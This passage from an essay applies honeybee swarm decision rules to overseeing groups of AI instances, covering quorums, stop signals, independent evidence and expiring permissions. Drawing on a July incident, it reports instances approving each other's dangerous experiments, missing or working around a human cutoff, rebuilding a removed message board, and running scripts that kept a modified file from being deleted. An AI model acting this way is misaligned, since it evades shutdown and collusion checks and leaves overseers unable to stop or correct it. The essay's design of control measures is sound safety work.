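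Copies also make correlated errors, so adding more of them may help less than adding a different kind of judge. In the earlier example where copies shared a common draw in 30% of cases, a quorum of 10 still left 6.1% of decisions wrong. With a quorum of 5 and a human who independently rejected half of the wrong decisions, the figure would be 3.7%.

The members of a quorum should also have nothing to gain from the action. In July, one instance approved another's dangerous experiment on condition that the other accept "permadeath", the permanent loss of its target program. The approver's side would learn something whatever happened, while the volunteer would almost certainly fail its task. Bee scouts share an interest in finding a good home. An operator who uses a quorum like theirs for AI instances has to give the instances a common interest or choose judges from outside the group.

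### Stop signals from members and humans

The July holds and vetoes show that AI instances can send stop signals and sometimes obey them, although these instances used these signals almost entirely to protect their own project. A bee's stop signal is similarly limited, because it weakens support for a rival site but not for the move itself.

If any member can stop the group, false alarms become a problem. If each of 20 instances independently sends a false stop signal in 1% of tasks, at least one will do so in about 18% of tasks. Requiring signals from two instances reduces this to about 1.7%, much as a dancing bee usually needs several signals before she stops. But then an instance that was alone in noticing a real danger couldn't stop the group. A compromise is to let one signal pause a single action until a human has reviewed it, and to require two to stop the whole group. This design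 draws on the bee example, but it would need testing with AI instances, including ones that have a reason to obstruct each other, like those in Anthropic's programming-language experiment.

A human's stop signal should work whether or not the instances agree with it. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the instances' access, which ended the attack regardless of what they wanted. However, some of them did not realize they had been told to stop. One thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another, whose login token for a different service had expired, considered making a new one.

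An overseer should probably cut off access to prevent an action and also tell instances clearly not to look for another way to do it. Replacing the server in July removed one message board, but instances soon built another. A tester could compare groups that lose a channel without explanation to groups that are also told not to replace it.

### Independent evidence before a vote

In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, the groups went wrong because they failed to pool facts that a lone instance used well. An operator could therefore have each instance write down what it knows before it learns what the others prefer, and give everyone the combined list before they vote. This should bring the group closer to the lone instance's position, but the experiment did not test the procedure, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

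Instances would still have to judge which facts to trust. Anthropic notes that human institutions make trust depend on circumstances, as when courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. Instances could do something similar with a list of facts if each entry included its source and a way for another instance to check it.

In Riedl's game, personas made instances behave more distinctly, which is useful when a task needs varied responses, but they are not a substitute for different evidence. Instances playing a cattle rancher and an accountant still read the same file with the same weights, so neither checks the evidence independently, as a recruited bee does.

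### Support that lapses unless renewed

Bees stop advertising a site after a while unless new visitors also find it good. An operator could similarly make an instance's vote, claim or permission expire unless the instance renews it.

Experiments with AI suggest that expiry alone may not be enough. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 "stubborn" members, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma instances and later removed them. The group adopted the stubborn members' opinion and kept it after they were removed, because the ordinary instances were by then renewing one another's support for it. With a different pair of opinions, outside the metastable region, the group returned to its original view even after 225 stubborn members had been added and removed.

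Renewal should therefore require a fresh judgment. Suppose that a share r of renewals come from instances that cannot see what the others think, and that these instances choose as they would if opinion were evenly split. The equation for where a group settles becomes

m = (1 − r)·tanh[β(m + h)] + r·tanh(βh).

With a bias of h = 0.2, the metastable state disappears once r exceeds about 6% for a conformity strength of β = 2, or about 22% for β = 4. A fairly small number of independent checks could therefore free a group from an opinion its members don't favour, though a strongly conformist model needs more. The fitted rule predicts this, and an experimenter could test it by hiding the majority from a random selection of instances in each round. Independent checks would not help if the members' own bias were the problem.

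Instances can also defeat an expiry rule by running scripts that renew a claim indefinitely without anyone reconsidering it. A bee, by contrast, can't stop her dance from fading. In July, two instances agreed to protect a modified target program they had placed in shared storage. Each ran a script that replaced the file if it disappeared, so the file would survive if either instance crashed.

Permissions are easier to control because the operator's own systems can enforce the time limit. If the keys that the July attackers left in shared storage had expired after a few hours and only a human could renew them, they would have been much less useful to the instances that found them later.
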